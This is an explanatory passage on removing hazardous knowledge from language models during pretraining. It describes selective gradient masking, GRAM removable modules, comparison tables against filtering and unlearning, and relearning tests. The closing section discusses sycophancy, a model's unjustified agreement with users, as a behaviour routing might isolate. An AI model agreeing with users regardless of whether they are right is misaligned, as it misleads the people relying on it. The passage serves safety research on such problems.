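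A later experiment used selective gradient masking to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For comparison, one filter deleted only biology articles from the training data, and a stricter one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Selective gradient masking removed more knowledge of biology than either filter. It damaged knowledge of the related subjects less than the strict filter did but more than the narrow filter. It needed about 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

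The removal also resisted retraining. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU returned to the ordinary model's level in biology after 50 steps of training on text that was half biology. The narrowly filtered model took 325 steps, while the strictly filtered model and the model trained with selective gradient masking both took 350. Part of the masked model's resistance may come from its being slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues allowed for that, the later part of its relearning resembled that of the narrowly filtered model.

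### How GRAM adds removable modules

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), the method that Roland and colleagues proposed, lets developers switch several subjects on or off separately. Each layer has a large core MLP for general knowledge and a small auxiliary module for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the modules that are switched on:

output = core(x) + m_1 · module_1(x) + … + m_k · module_k(x)

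Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The update rule depends on the kind of batch, meaning the group of texts that the model processes before each update:

- For a core batch, the core is always on. With a fixed probability, one randomly chosen module is on too. Every active part learns from the batch.
- For an auxiliary batch, such as virology papers, the core and the virology module are on. The module always learns from the batch, while the core and the other shared parts learn from it only some of the time.
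- For an unlabelled batch, all parts are on and all of them learn.

The probability that the core learns from auxiliary batches controls a trade-off between keeping wanted knowledge and removing the rest. Roland and colleagues measured it with the compute ratio they also used for filtered models. Suppose an ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.5 on virology papers. A second model has a loss of 2.8, which the ordinary model reached at step 4,000. The second model's compute ratio on virology is 4,000/10,000, or 0.4. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and as low as possible for the others. It rarely approaches zero, because general knowledge of language helps a model predict any text.

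In tests on children's stories, the core never learned from auxiliary batches in one run and always did in another. General performance was better in the second run, with a core ratio of 0.97 compared with 0.90, but removal was weaker, with the ratio on removed topics rising from 0.69 to 0.89.

The core also needs some training with the modules switched off. When a module was on in every core batch, the core came to depend on it, and switching all modules off reduced the core ratio to 0.79. When a module was on in about half the core batches, the core worked about equally well with or without one.

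### GRAM compared with filtering

The first full comparison used 26-million-parameter models and four removable story topics. GRAM covered every combination of topics in one training run. FT-LoRA trains a model on the core data, then adds a small set of weights for each topic. MaxEnt unlearns topics after training. The last column gives the ratio on removed topics after brief training on stories about them.

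| Method | Core | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM performed nearly as well as filtering did on the material to be kept, and it removed topics about equally well. MaxEnt also preserved performance on the kept material, but almost all of the removed ability came back.

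Roland and colleagues then trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. On core, kept and removed subjects, GRAM and FT-LoRA gave results close to those from filtering. Filtering took five times as much training computation because it needed five models.

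GRAM held up about as well as filtering in the relearning test. The test used about 500,000 tokens from each removed subject, or 1.3% of the original training data on that subject, which was enough to reverse most of MaxEnt's unlearning.

FT-LoRA's good result shows that updating separate modules throughout pretraining isn't always necessary. But developers could switch on several GRAM modules together without losing performance, which allows 16 combinations of the four subjects, whereas FT-LoRA performed worse when all its added weights were active. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. In a test with 400-million-parameter models and labels on only half the data, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both FT-LoRA and filtering. GRAM's core ratio was 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99.

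GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size up to 5 billion parameters, so its removal also became more complete as the models grew. Resistance to relearning increased too, partly because the relearning sample stayed the same size while the original training data grew. The researchers trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM's result on virology, the subject it was meant to keep, did not fit the trend. The researchers attribute this to their training settings.

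### What the method requires

The separation GRAM relies on has to develop during pretraining, so a developer can't add GRAM to an existing model by switching off a few parts. Trying it therefore costs far more than trying a prompt, an ordinary ablation or a short round of preference training. Roland and colleagues also warn that GRAM would complicate a commercial training system. Jin, Ma and colleagues' method may avoid the new pretraining run, because it moves knowledge in existing open-weight models into removable parts.

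Someone also has to label the texts that belong to the restricted subject, although absorption makes labelling mistakes less harmful. According to Shilov and colleagues, one classifier for hazardous biology found 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Using it as a filter would have discarded more than 8% of the training data.

The evidence on collateral damage is also narrower than the evidence for many ablations of finished models. Both studies measured how well models predict text, but not whether they could answer questions, write programs or hold a conversation. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later instruction training or RLHF would preserve the separation between modules. No module can prevent a model from using hazardous information that a user puts in the prompt.

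### From subject knowledge to sycophancy

GRAM's modules separate subjects, but sycophancy can appear in a conversation about any subject. It is also harder to label, because a classifier can recognise a virology paper from its vocabulary, while identifying sycophancy requires knowing whether the user is right. If the labels marked all agreement as unwanted, the module might learn to agree in general.

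There is some evidence that routing can separate behaviours as well as knowledge. Cloud and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small network to move around a grid towards two kinds of target, diamonds and ghosts. They routed the two behaviours to different modules. After they ablated the ghost module, the network favoured diamonds. This worked even when only 1% of the training data had labels. But the two targets occupied different squares, which made them much easier to tell apart than justified and unjustified agreement.

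Sycophancy also seems to develop partly after pretraining, when Llama-3.1-8B's opinion heads became stronger. A module trained only during pretraining might miss this change. Developers would probably have to continue the routing through preference training. They would send updates from unjustified agreement to a removable module, and train justified agreement with that module switched off. None of these studies tried this.
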